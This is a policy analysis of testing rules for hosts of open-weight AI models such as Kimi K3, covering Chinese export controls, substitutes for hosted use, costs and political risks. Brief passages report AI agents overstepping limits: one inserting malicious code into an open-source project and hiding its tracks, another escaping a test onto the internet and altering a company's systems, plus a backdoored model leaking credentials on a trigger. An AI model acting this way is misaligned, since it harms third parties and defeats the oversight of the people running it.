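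Chinese export controls would require developers to get a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including the weights, source code and architecture. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, this would apply to a large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities. Separate entries would ban exports of some tools that write malicious code and require licences for some that look for software flaws.

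The parameter threshold matters most now. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. But four Chinese models, including K3, had more than two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk notes that developers could avoid this threshold by making their models slightly smaller. It is harder to predict which models would meet the top-ten condition, because the draft names no ranking body and covers measures as different as safety, training efficiency and worldwide use.

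The draft treats hosted access more leniently than the transfer of weights. The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to its answers to questions reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A foreign customer who sends requests to a model in China receives answers but no weights. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, adds that handing over weights can be an export even if the developer keeps the intellectual property.

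| How a developer supplies a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Publishing the weights openly | Automatic licence; outside the controls once public |
| Running the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Giving unpublished weights to a foreign host | Licence |

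The rule in the last row would affect hosts that receive weights before release, as Baseten did with K3, but not hosts that wait for publication. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville's view that the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Colville also said it was unclear how the promised immediate clearance for open models would work.

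Moonshot reportedly plans to rent accelerators in Europe. The ministry offered automatic licences for a developer's "own cloud" abroad, but chips rented from another company might not qualify.

#### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the draft does not appear to have become final by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still describes it as a proposal.

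One part, a registration requirement, has applied since 16 October. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register certain exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce, including outright sales and licences for foreign use. Registration gives officials information but is not an export licence. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list and suggests that the government wants better data before deciding what to license.

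Open releases have continued. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, cites a Chinese state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Moonshot followed in November with an open release of K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the draft's parameter threshold. The draft could let Beijing delay such a release, but so far it has promised to make open releases easy.

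### Whether the duty follows the maker or the host

Suppose new tests found that K3 gave effective help with making a biological weapon. The European Commission would write to Moonshot in Beijing. It could fine the company and ask it to withdraw the model, but a European host running an unchanged copy would not have to stop because of that request. In China, regulators could order every public service running K3 to suspend it, including services whose operators did not help develop it.

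The EU's duty applies to the model's maker, while China's filing duty applies to whoever offers the model to the public. China's export controls would also apply to the maker, since they cover the company that sends technology out of the country. They would work better against Moonshot than the EU's rules do, because Moonshot's staff and offices are in China. But once Moonshot had published the weights, a foreign host could download and run them without a Chinese licence.

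The EU could close its gap by extending Article 93 to anyone who makes a model available in Europe. The Commission could then send the same order to Moonshot and to each host. It would not need to make hosts repeat the developer's tests, since China's lighter registration for apps shows that one approval of a model can serve many companies.

When a foreign service ignores China's filing rules, the authorities can also block it for most people in the country. Europe and the United States lack this means of enforcement, so an American or European rule would have to rely more on hosts' local staff, assets and payments. It would have less effect on a host that had none of these within reach.

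## Where use would move if hosts refused untested models

If American hosts refused to serve an untested model, its weights would still be online. Customers could use a host in another country, run the model on their own server, or install it on rented accelerators. Customers who didn't need that particular model could run a smaller open model on a local machine. The table gives the cost and delay of each option, using Kimi K3 as the refused model and the hardware costs from earlier sections.

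| Substitute | Cost | Delay | Who could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host in another country | About the same per token | Minutes for an individual, longer for a company that has to approve a new supplier | Anyone willing to send their data abroad |
| Company-owned server | About $158,000 a year for eight B300s, plus staff | Probably weeks or months to get the chips, then about a day to install the model | Firms with steady demand |
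| Bare rental | About $18 an hour, plus the rental company's margin | Hours | Anyone with the money and an experienced engineer |
| Smaller model on a local machine | About $2,500 to $3,400 for a graphics card | Less than a day once the card arrives | Almost anyone who accepts a weaker model |

### Hosts in other countries

For an individual, a foreign host such as Moonshot is the easiest substitute. A company that switched to Moonshot would be sending its code or its customers' data to a supplier in China, so it might prefer a host in a third country. That host would need suitable chips.

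In October 2023, few countries had cloud data centres with GPUs for AI. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, counted the cloud regions (clusters of data centres in one area) of six large companies, three American and three Chinese. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia GPUs used for AI. China had 27 of those 101 regions, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the best chip available.

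The census is more than three years old, left out smaller cloud companies and Google's own AI chips, and counted places rather than chips. But the broader pattern probably still holds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

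A tenth would be too little if most American users wanted to move at once, but plenty for a small group. If the 8,000 accelerators Moonshot reportedly wanted to rent in Europe were H200s, they would be enough for 500 of the smallest K3 servers. At the load the Hugging Face user tested, those servers could handle about 27,000 requests at once.

American law can still reach some customers who move abroad. Ansari cites research that distinguishes the country where a data centre is located from the home countries of its operator and its chipmaker. These are mostly the same for a training run but often differ for inference. For example, an Amazon data centre in the Netherlands is under Dutch law, but Congress could also require Amazon to apply an American testing rule there.

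A foreign host with no American owner may still depend on American chips. An expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that China's public clouds would avoid openly offering smuggled GPUs, because they could lose their legal business with Nvidia. That dependence would give these hosts a reason to meet any testing condition the United States attached to its chip exports.

### Company-owned servers

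A test-before-hosting rule would not stop a company from running K3 on its own server for its staff, which would also keep the company's data in-house. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says that open weights complicate provider-based rules partly because a company can run the model on trusted domestic machines without sending its prompts to the developer. The paper adds that risks in the weights themselves still need independent evaluation.

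Whether running a server is cheaper than buying tokens depends on how busy the server is. Eight B300s cost $158,000 a year, which would buy about 184 billion tokens from Moonshot at the average price for agent work. On SemiAnalysis' figures, the server could process that many tokens in a year by running about four hours a day. If staff and more expensive chips doubled the cost, it would have to run about eight hours a day to break even.

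A large company that uses AI agents throughout the working day could therefore replace its host with its own system without paying more, but it would have to wait for the chips and maintain the system itself.

### Bare rental

Renting avoids the wait and the yearly bill. A working day's rental would cost a few hundred dollars at most, and a customer with a fast connection could download and start K3 in less than an hour.

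The rental company cannot normally see which model is running, but it knows who is paying. Being identifiable matters little to an ordinary firm, but someone planning a crime would leave a payment record or have to make an effort to hide it.

Renting also makes private use harder to distinguish from hosting. Fifty people could easily share one server, at about $260 each per month at the owner's rate. The member who ran it would be doing what a host does. A rule would have to specify whether that person must use a tested model, and a regulator would struggle to find such groups.

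### Smaller models on local machines

Many people already run open models without a host. Lee and colleagues report that popular tools for running models locally, such as Ollama and LM Studio, are built on llama.cpp. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware. Of the downloads labelled by hardware, 24% were for Nvidia chips, 9% for Apple and 6% for Huawei, so no single chip maker controls access to small models. But Lee and colleagues say most people still reach language models through the cloud.

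The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for Ollama servers that outsiders could reach, which gives an idea of the scale. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), which also lists the United States, Germany, France, South Korea and India among the countries with the most. The servers were in homes as well as data centres, and lacked the guardrails and monitoring that hosts normally provide.

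The true number of self-run models is probably much higher, because a scan misses machines behind a home router or a company firewall. But the figure also includes servers that appeared only briefly. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that 23,000 of the servers accounted for most of the activity during 293 days of scanning. On about half of all the servers, models could run code or connect to other systems as well as write text. Very few of the servers could have been running a model as large as K3.

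#### How long consumer hardware takes to catch up

The research group Epoch AI compared models small enough for a single gaming GPU with the best models of any size. It found that a card costing less than $2,500 could match the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. (Lee and colleagues give a current price of about $3,400 for a suitable card, up from $1,599 in early 2023.)

For example, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters in July 2025. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights need about 16 GB of memory. In Epoch's data, it scores 53 points on a general index of ability, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of December 2024. On a test of hard science questions, the Qwen3 model scored 71% and o1 75%. But by August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 69 points on the general index.

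Large open models also lag the best closed ones, by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index. If a large open model is four months behind at release, and models that run on a gaming GPU are 6 to 12 months behind, a gaming GPU should be able to run an equally capable model two to eight months after the large one's release. For K3, that means between late September 2026 and late March 2027.

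This estimate is probably too short for dangerous abilities. Epoch's comparison of gaming GPUs stops in August 2025, and Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, which makes the delay look shorter than it is. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to attack a network over dozens of steps, as K3 did in the government tests.

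Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this trend. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which alone would only have halved the price over two years. The rest of the drop must have come mainly from smaller models, better software and competition between suppliers. A person who cannot afford to run K3 would therefore do better to wait for a small model that matches it than for cheap B300s.

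A testing rule for hosts can delay access to a dangerous ability, but for most people the delay ends when a model small enough to run on a gaming GPU has the same ability. Users of such a model would not need a host, and the model would be far below any size threshold lawmakers are likely to choose.

### How far the rule binds different users

**Ordinary firms** would mostly follow the rule and barely notice it. If an American host dropped K3, the simplest response would be to switch to a tested model on the same host. Few firms need K3 in particular, and most have legal departments that would object to an obscure foreign host. The main exceptions are companies that have built a product around K3 and those with enough demand to run it on their own server, which would be legal.

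**Criminals with modest means** have more reason to look for a way around the rule. They would lose their most convenient access to the strongest open models, but they could still use a foreign host, rent machines or buy a gaming GPU. These alternatives would be slower, more expensive or less capable. Someone with little technical skill would probably end up with a small local model or a foreign service.

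Ansari's ratings show a similar pattern among users who stay with a host. He judged 13 of his 20 tools adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against state-level users. The ratings measure how well hosts can control customers, so they do not apply to users who have moved to a private server.

**States and well-funded groups** would hardly be constrained, because they can buy servers, hire engineers and keep a copy of every model they want. Export controls have not stopped determined buyers from getting chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. The US Justice Department had broken it up by December 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips if all were H200s, enough for some 330 of the smallest K3 servers.

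### Whether recorded misuse ran on hosts

The rule would prevent more harm if most misuse of open models happened on hosts. No public count appears to separate recorded misuse of hosted models from that of self-run models, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

MacCarthy acknowledges that some of the most disturbing incidents came from agents using closed models, which run on their developers' or partners' servers. In a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then cover its tracks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, got onto the internet during a security test because an outside tester had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. In these cases the models exceeded their instructions without anyone setting out to misuse them.

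The clearest example of an open model giving a dangerous answer is the response to Yoon's question about poliovirus, but he was a researcher demonstrating the risk. The best-documented use of a self-run open model in connection with a real attack is Hugging Face's July 2026 investigation, in which the model helped the victim.

Even a large collection of cases would probably understate misuse of self-run models. A host keeps account records and can notice suspicious series of requests, whereas no outside party monitors a private server. The SentinelOne survey found many servers that criminals could use, including servers belonging to other people, but an exposed server is not evidence of a crime. Investigators could improve the evidence by recording which model the attacker used in each AI-assisted attack and who was running it.

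### Estimating the share of use covered

The share of a model's use that a rule covers depends on four things:

covered share = hosted share × share of hosts within the law's reach × share whose model can be identified × (1 − share that moves away)

Suppose hosts handle 90% of a frontier-scale open model's use, the law can reach 70% of that use, and hosts can identify the model in 90% of those cases. The rule then initially covers 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 57%, of all use. If a fifth of that moves elsewhere, the rule still covers about 45% of all use.

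These values are illustrative, though the 70% is plausible for K3. Two of K3's eight known hosts are Chinese, so if all eight had equal traffic, American law could reach at most 75% of that traffic through the hosts. A customer who switches to a tested model does not count as moving away, because the rule has worked as intended.

| Case | Hosted | Within reach | Identifiable | Moves away | Covered |
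|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 90% | 70% | 90% | 20% | 45% |
| Large companies run their own servers | 60% | 70% | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Foreign hosts have most of the market | 90% | 40% | 90% | 20% | 26% |
| Half of the covered use moves away | 90% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 28% |

The last case is more likely if a model fails its test and hosts must drop it. If hosts could keep serving it with filters and customer checks, most legitimate customers would have no reason to leave.

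#### Why covered use is not covered risk

The formula gives a token used for bookkeeping the same weight as one used to plan an attack. People who want a model for an attack are also more likely than ordinary customers to move. If 80% of them left instead of 20%, the rule would cover only about 11% of their use.

Unlike the risk of deliberate misuse, the risk of accidents roughly follows the amount of use, because an agent can break out of its limits while doing ordinary work for an honest customer. MacCarthy argues for testing partly because he thinks the ordinary use of open models carries foreseeable risks. A reasonable first estimate is that the rule would cover 45% of the accident risk. If accidents and deliberate misuse each made up half of the total risk, the rule would cover about 28% of it.

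Even this estimate treats all attackers as equally dangerous. One state agency with its own data centre could do more harm than hundreds of amateurs, and the rule would not cover any of its use. It is therefore fair to claim that the rule reduces accidents and casual misuse, but the estimate gives little support for relying on it against a planned attack by a capable group.

### The argument that restrictions move the risk

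In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make AI less safe by moving use that could have been audited to places where nobody monitors it. He expects that if a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI without approval, countries without their own chips will depend more on foreign clouds, and demand will move to providers outside Western rules.

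According to Ansari's summary, Lee Alexander's *The Efficiency Shock in AI Governance* (2026) argues that capable, efficient open models make control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, because a few cloud providers no longer control where people run AI. An article in Just Security similarly argues that China's open models have spread in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

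Alexander's point is right for small models, as the 175,000 visible Ollama servers show. It is weaker for K3, which most individuals and small firms can afford to use only through a host. But the trend in consumer hardware supports Alexander's point, because models at each level of ability can eventually run on machines that no host controls.

Gomes cites the chip-smuggling case as evidence of displacement. It shows that some buyers will break the law to get restricted goods, but those orders were large and valuable, and most K3 customers have much less at stake. He also cites Hugging Face's growth to more than two million public models by 2025, but this happened while people could freely publish and download open models, so a restriction on them cannot have caused it.

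His survey evidence concerns companies' own bans. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure is the share of organisations with at least some suspected use, not the share of employees who broke the rule. The survey shows that people ignore a ban when the forbidden service is easy to reach, but under a testing rule the American host would no longer offer the untested model at all.

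The closest thing to a real trial was the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which cut off users around the world. Lawfare reports that the order damaged users' trust even after the government reversed it. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate." Both companies evidently expected some customers to move, but their advertising does not show how many did. The order also withdrew the models with almost no warning, whereas a testing rule could give customers notice and leave other models available.

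Gomes' argument is strongest against a ban with no alternative. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep a larger share of use visible to auditors, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. A testing rule that approved most models, some of them with filters, would resemble this arrangement. Gomes prefers to leave the weights open and build the checks into the chips, which would also cover private servers. However, the necessary attestation is not yet a normal part of renting accelerators.

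### MacCarthy's reply

MacCarthy answers a version of the same objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He says governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break those laws. A banned model would become as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards or other goods on the dark web.

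The evidence supports him on ordinary users. They have tested models to choose from, and most lack the hardware and skill to run K3 themselves. The campaign against counterfeit software sellers' bank accounts showed that sustained pressure on suppliers can shrink an illegal trade without ending it. But those sellers needed card payments from the public, while someone who runs a model privately doesn't need to sell anything.

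His comparison also fits a complete ban better than a rule for hosts. Under a test-before-hosting rule, people could still legally download K3 and run it on a private server, so the model would not carry the stigma of the dark web. Only cost and inconvenience would deter them. Extending the rule to downloads would add a legal deterrent, but it would also raise the free-speech problems that a rule for hosts mostly avoids.

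MacCarthy proposes international cooperation, especially with China, to address use that moves abroad. He thinks the United States and China could agree on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, since their police already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. He also thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if it required every model, open or closed, to meet its safety rules before entering the American market.

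Moonshot's attempts to earn a share of American hosts' revenue suggest that access to the American market matters to Chinese developers. China could also carry out its side of an agreement, because it already requires public AI services to file with its regulator. Other countries would have to join too, or hosts could move to the ones that hadn't.

The rules against money laundering show how much work international coordination takes. Ansari considers them the closest precedent for supervising inference, because they also rely on private companies to check many small transactions. They now cover more than 200 jurisdictions after some thirty years of gradual adoption, and he attributes their survival to the international bodies that coordinate them. A model that runs on a gaming GPU may match a large open model within a year, so an agreement on hosts that took even a few years to negotiate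 would come too late for the models available when talks began.

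## What a test-before-hosting rule would cost, and for whom

In the American dispute over open-weight models, companies and think tanks have argued about banning Chinese models and about making developers test their models before release, but hardly anyone has argued about hosts directly. Some of the objections to those proposals also apply to a testing rule for hosts. Others apply less, and a few costs arise only when the rule applies to hosts.

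### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3 launched, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories. The signatories argue that open weights let companies use advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They also expect open weights to increase competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers. They admit that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

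The letter's signatories support rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but the letter doesn't mention duties on hosts. A supporter of testing could cite K3's successful attack on a simulated network as a demonstrated danger, though an opponent could answer that a simulated attack harms nobody.

ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories four days later, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 270 by 3 August, including Amazon. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban* puts the number at 179 companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon. But it also quotes a call for "proportionate safeguards" that does not appear in Nvidia's letter, so it may have combined that letter with a separate one from nearly 200 start-ups. According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley*, those start-ups asked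 President Trump on 22 July to use targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models.

Many signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Four of K3's eight known hosts signed (Amazon, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’* that "Free AI should be great for chips." In August, Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to Știrile ProTV's *De ce Trump şi JD Vance au intervenit personal*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting. Hugging Face passes customers' requests to hosts such as Baseten, so a rule on hosts could affect Nvidia through both its chip sales and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google also signed, but their commercial interest in doing so is less clear because both mainly sell closed models.

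Huang followed the letter with meetings in Congress and a security alliance. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack* reports that Nvidia and 36 other companies agreed to share open models and defensive tools. The alliance does not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Huang does not reject all testing. He said in a written statement in December that the use of open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*.

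### Anthropic's call for testing

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He approved of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

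Amodei wants models tested before release and does not propose a duty on hosts. He accepts that the tests would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. He also points out that nobody can withdraw published weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he had written that governments should have the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". For a model like K3, an order to hosts is about the closest a government could come to reversing a release.

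He argues that barring American businesses from open models would not stop attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This argument also counts against a rule on hosts. Hosts serve individuals too, but the most capable attackers would not need a host.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since a test that K3 failed could remove a cheap rival to its models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the proposal defensible in principle but notes that it is also the position of a well-capitalised company. However, the same tests would apply to Anthropic, and would require stronger safeguards on the American models that beat K3 at attacking networks.

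The Trump administration took the opposite view and left open-weight models out of its voluntary tests. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that any regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was finished, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This objection applies to any testing rule, but it is strongest against technical requirements written into law and weaker against a list of approved models that a regulator can amend in a day.

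### Small hosts and fixed costs

A safety test costs about the same for a host with ten customers as for one with ten thousand, so small hosts would spend a larger share of their revenue on it. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Together AI and Fireworks have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, while some of their competitors are tiny.

No host appears to have published an estimate of what a testing duty would cost. Suppose ten new models need testing each year and ten hosts want to offer each one. As in the earlier example, testing a model's weights costs $500,000 and testing one host's service costs $50,000. The table shows the yearly cost as a share of a host's revenue.

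| Host's yearly revenue | Hosts split the weights tests equally ($1 million each) | Government pays for the weights tests ($500,000 each) | Hosts also use filters that have already passed ($50,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 33% | 17% | 1.7% |
| $20 million | 5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

Even with shared results from the weights tests, the smallest host would spend a sixth of its revenue on testing its own services. The last column covers the case where a laboratory has already tested a standard set of filters with each model. A host that installed those filters would need only a check of the installation, at an assumed $5,000 per model.

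Size thresholds could also help, depending on what they measure. Exempting small hosts would leave a large gap, because a host with less than $20 million in revenue could still serve thousands of K3 requests at once. An exemption for less capable models, like the one Amodei describes, would be safer. Small hosts would avoid the cost of testing most of their catalogues but would still have to test K3.

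#### Large clouds that sell closed models

Google develops closed models, while Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' closed models alongside open ones. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If testing K3 were slow or expensive, these companies could sell customers a closed model instead, while a host that specialises in open models would have less to offer.

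A waiting period would also reduce the specialists' speed advantage. Under the 30-day test considered earlier, Baseten's lead over Amazon would have shrunk from 53 days to 23, or to 34 if testers had started with Moonshot's own service.

This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the large clouds run the tests or set the pass mark for their competitors. It does not show that they want to keep open models out. All three signed the industry letter, and Amazon added K3 to its catalogue despite threats of sanctions against Moonshot.

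Small hosts would bear the burden, and specialists would lose their lead, only because the rule makes hosts responsible for testing. If developers had to pay for the tests instead, small developers would face the same fixed-cost problem, but a small host could sell any approved model without paying for its own test.

### Prices

Competition among hosts pushes the prices of open models towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. K3's price has not fallen that far. DeepInfra charges about $0.82 per million tokens for agent work, while hardware costs a busy, very large host about $0.05. Losing two or three hosts might therefore change the price little at first, but the remaining hosts would have less reason to cut it later.

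Testing would raise the cost per token most for hosts with little traffic. If a host spent $100,000 testing K3 and processed a trillion tokens in a year, it would have to recover $0.10 per million tokens, about 12% of DeepInfra's price. With ten trillion tokens, the cost would be about 1% of the price. With 100 billion, it would be $1 per million tokens, more than the price itself. Small hosts would probably drop the model, and their customers would move to larger hosts.

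Customers would pay much more if a rule removed most cheap open models. Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese open-weight models cost 60–90% less than American alternatives. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to the Chinese models GLM and Kimi, and that its chief executive said this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. The Next Web quotes a start-up founder, Suhail Doshi, who predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if the government cut off access to Chinese models.

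Doshi was describing a ban. Start-ups could keep using K3 at a similar price under a rule that approved it with filters. Even if K3 failed, an older open model might be enough for many of them. AIgazine lists DeepInfra's prices for Kimi K2.5 at $0.45 per million input tokens and $2.25 per million output tokens, about a sixth of what DeepInfra charges for K3. Any testing rule could raise prices by rejecting cheap models, but only a rule on hosts would also reduce the number of companies selling approved models.

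Testing before hosting could also save customers money. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and Nvidia warn in a joint paper that companies running open-weight models may have to supply safeguards that a closed model's provider would normally handle. If a thousand companies each spent $5,000 checking K3, the total would be $5 million. At the illustrative prices, testing the weights once and the services of ten hosts would cost $1 million. Customers would still have to check how they used the model, but would not have to repeat the basic tests.

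### Defenders who need the same abilities

The industry letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. The best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked their investigation.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff needed a capable model so that AI agents could reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events that the attacker had left. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code to the model. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

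A rule on hosts would not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, because no host was involved. It could have stopped a company without suitable machines of its own. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so a 30-day test would have ended on 16 July, by which time Hugging Face had already used the model and published its account. Even after approval, a host's filters might have blocked the attack log, as the closed models' guardrails did.

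Such a company could still have rented eight H200s for about $10 an hour, plus the rental company's margin. One reader commented on Hugging Face's post that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers were enough to run GLM-5.2. Either option should be prepared in advance, since few companies want to learn how to install a large model during a break-in. Hugging Face recommends having a model "vetted and ready before an incident", and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

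A required test before release would have been worse for Hugging Face than one before hosting. If Z.ai had held back the weights for 30 days, Hugging Face could not have used them even on its own machines. Any testing rule would delay some defenders, but a rule that applies only to hosts would not delay those with the hardware to run the model themselves.

The incident provides little evidence about dangers other than hacking. Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders, and his main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software companies can often release a fix for a flaw within days. This difference supports limiting hacking abilities to verified customers but blocking detailed help with pathogens for everyone.

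### Data sent abroad

American companies can use a Chinese model without sending data to China if an American host runs it. The data company Snowflake, for example, added models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to its platform in August. It hosts them itself with its own guardrails, which reduces privacy concerns, according to Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026).

If a rule made American hosts drop K3, customers who switched to Moonshot's own service could lose this protection. The Manhattan Institute notes that Chinese law requires firms to cooperate with state intelligence work.

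This problem arises mainly because domestic hosts are the safer suppliers of a foreign model and also the easiest to regulate. Conditional approval would reduce the problem by letting hosts keep serving the model.

Domestic hosting does not remove every risk to data. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a back door in a small Qwen model. When the model encountered a particular trigger while working as a coding agent, it leaked the project's credentials. An American host could run such a model without noticing the back door, and a safety test could miss it too.

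### Government power over hosted models

A government that can make hosts drop a model for safety reasons might later use that power for other purposes. This concern grew in June 2026, when the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers around the world. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the order in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. On 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron led talks with other G7 leaders and technology executives about supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

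Some American politicians openly want other countries to depend on American AI. A document from Senator Tom Cotton's office urges that foreign customers build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies."

A test-before-hosting rule would give American officials a permanent list of approved models, and during a trade dispute they could remove a model and claim a safety reason. A French company that bought access to K3 from Together AI would then lose its supplier. But it would be better off than a Fable 5 customer was in June, because a European host could download K3's weights and serve the model instead. The company would depend on American approval only if Europe did not have enough chips.

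Officials might also use the tests to keep out Chinese competitors. In November, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A regulator would be under pressure to find a reason to fail K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) suggests that a ban on the most advanced Chinese models could keep OpenAI and Anthropic dominant.

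The government cut off Fable 5 without a testing law, so not having one offers little protection against abuse. A law with fixed criteria, published results and quick court review could make abuse harder. If K3 failed despite having a lower hacking score than an approved American model and equally good safeguards, anyone could see the discrepancy. But the law would not restrain officials much if they could still use export controls or sanctions whenever they disliked a test result.

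Political misuse is possible under any mandatory testing rule, but a duty on hosts makes it more disruptive. Besides delaying new models, which control over releases already allows, a regulator that controls hosting can shut down a service that thousands of companies already rely on.

### Scheduled American releases

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving customers more American open models to choose from. It argues that many developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open models too irregularly to plan around.

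The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats and against distillation. The institute proposes limiting this protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

Such a model would reach hosts with its weights already tested, so they could start selling it on the first day once their own filters had passed. Hosts would also lose less by rejecting a Chinese model if more tested models were available, because customers could switch to an American open model on the same host without sending their data abroad or paying for a closed model.

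The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone copying the laboratories' best work. The institute concedes that few models would meet all three conditions. Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tests, so an American laboratory that released the weights of its year-old models would probably offer something weaker than K3's successors.

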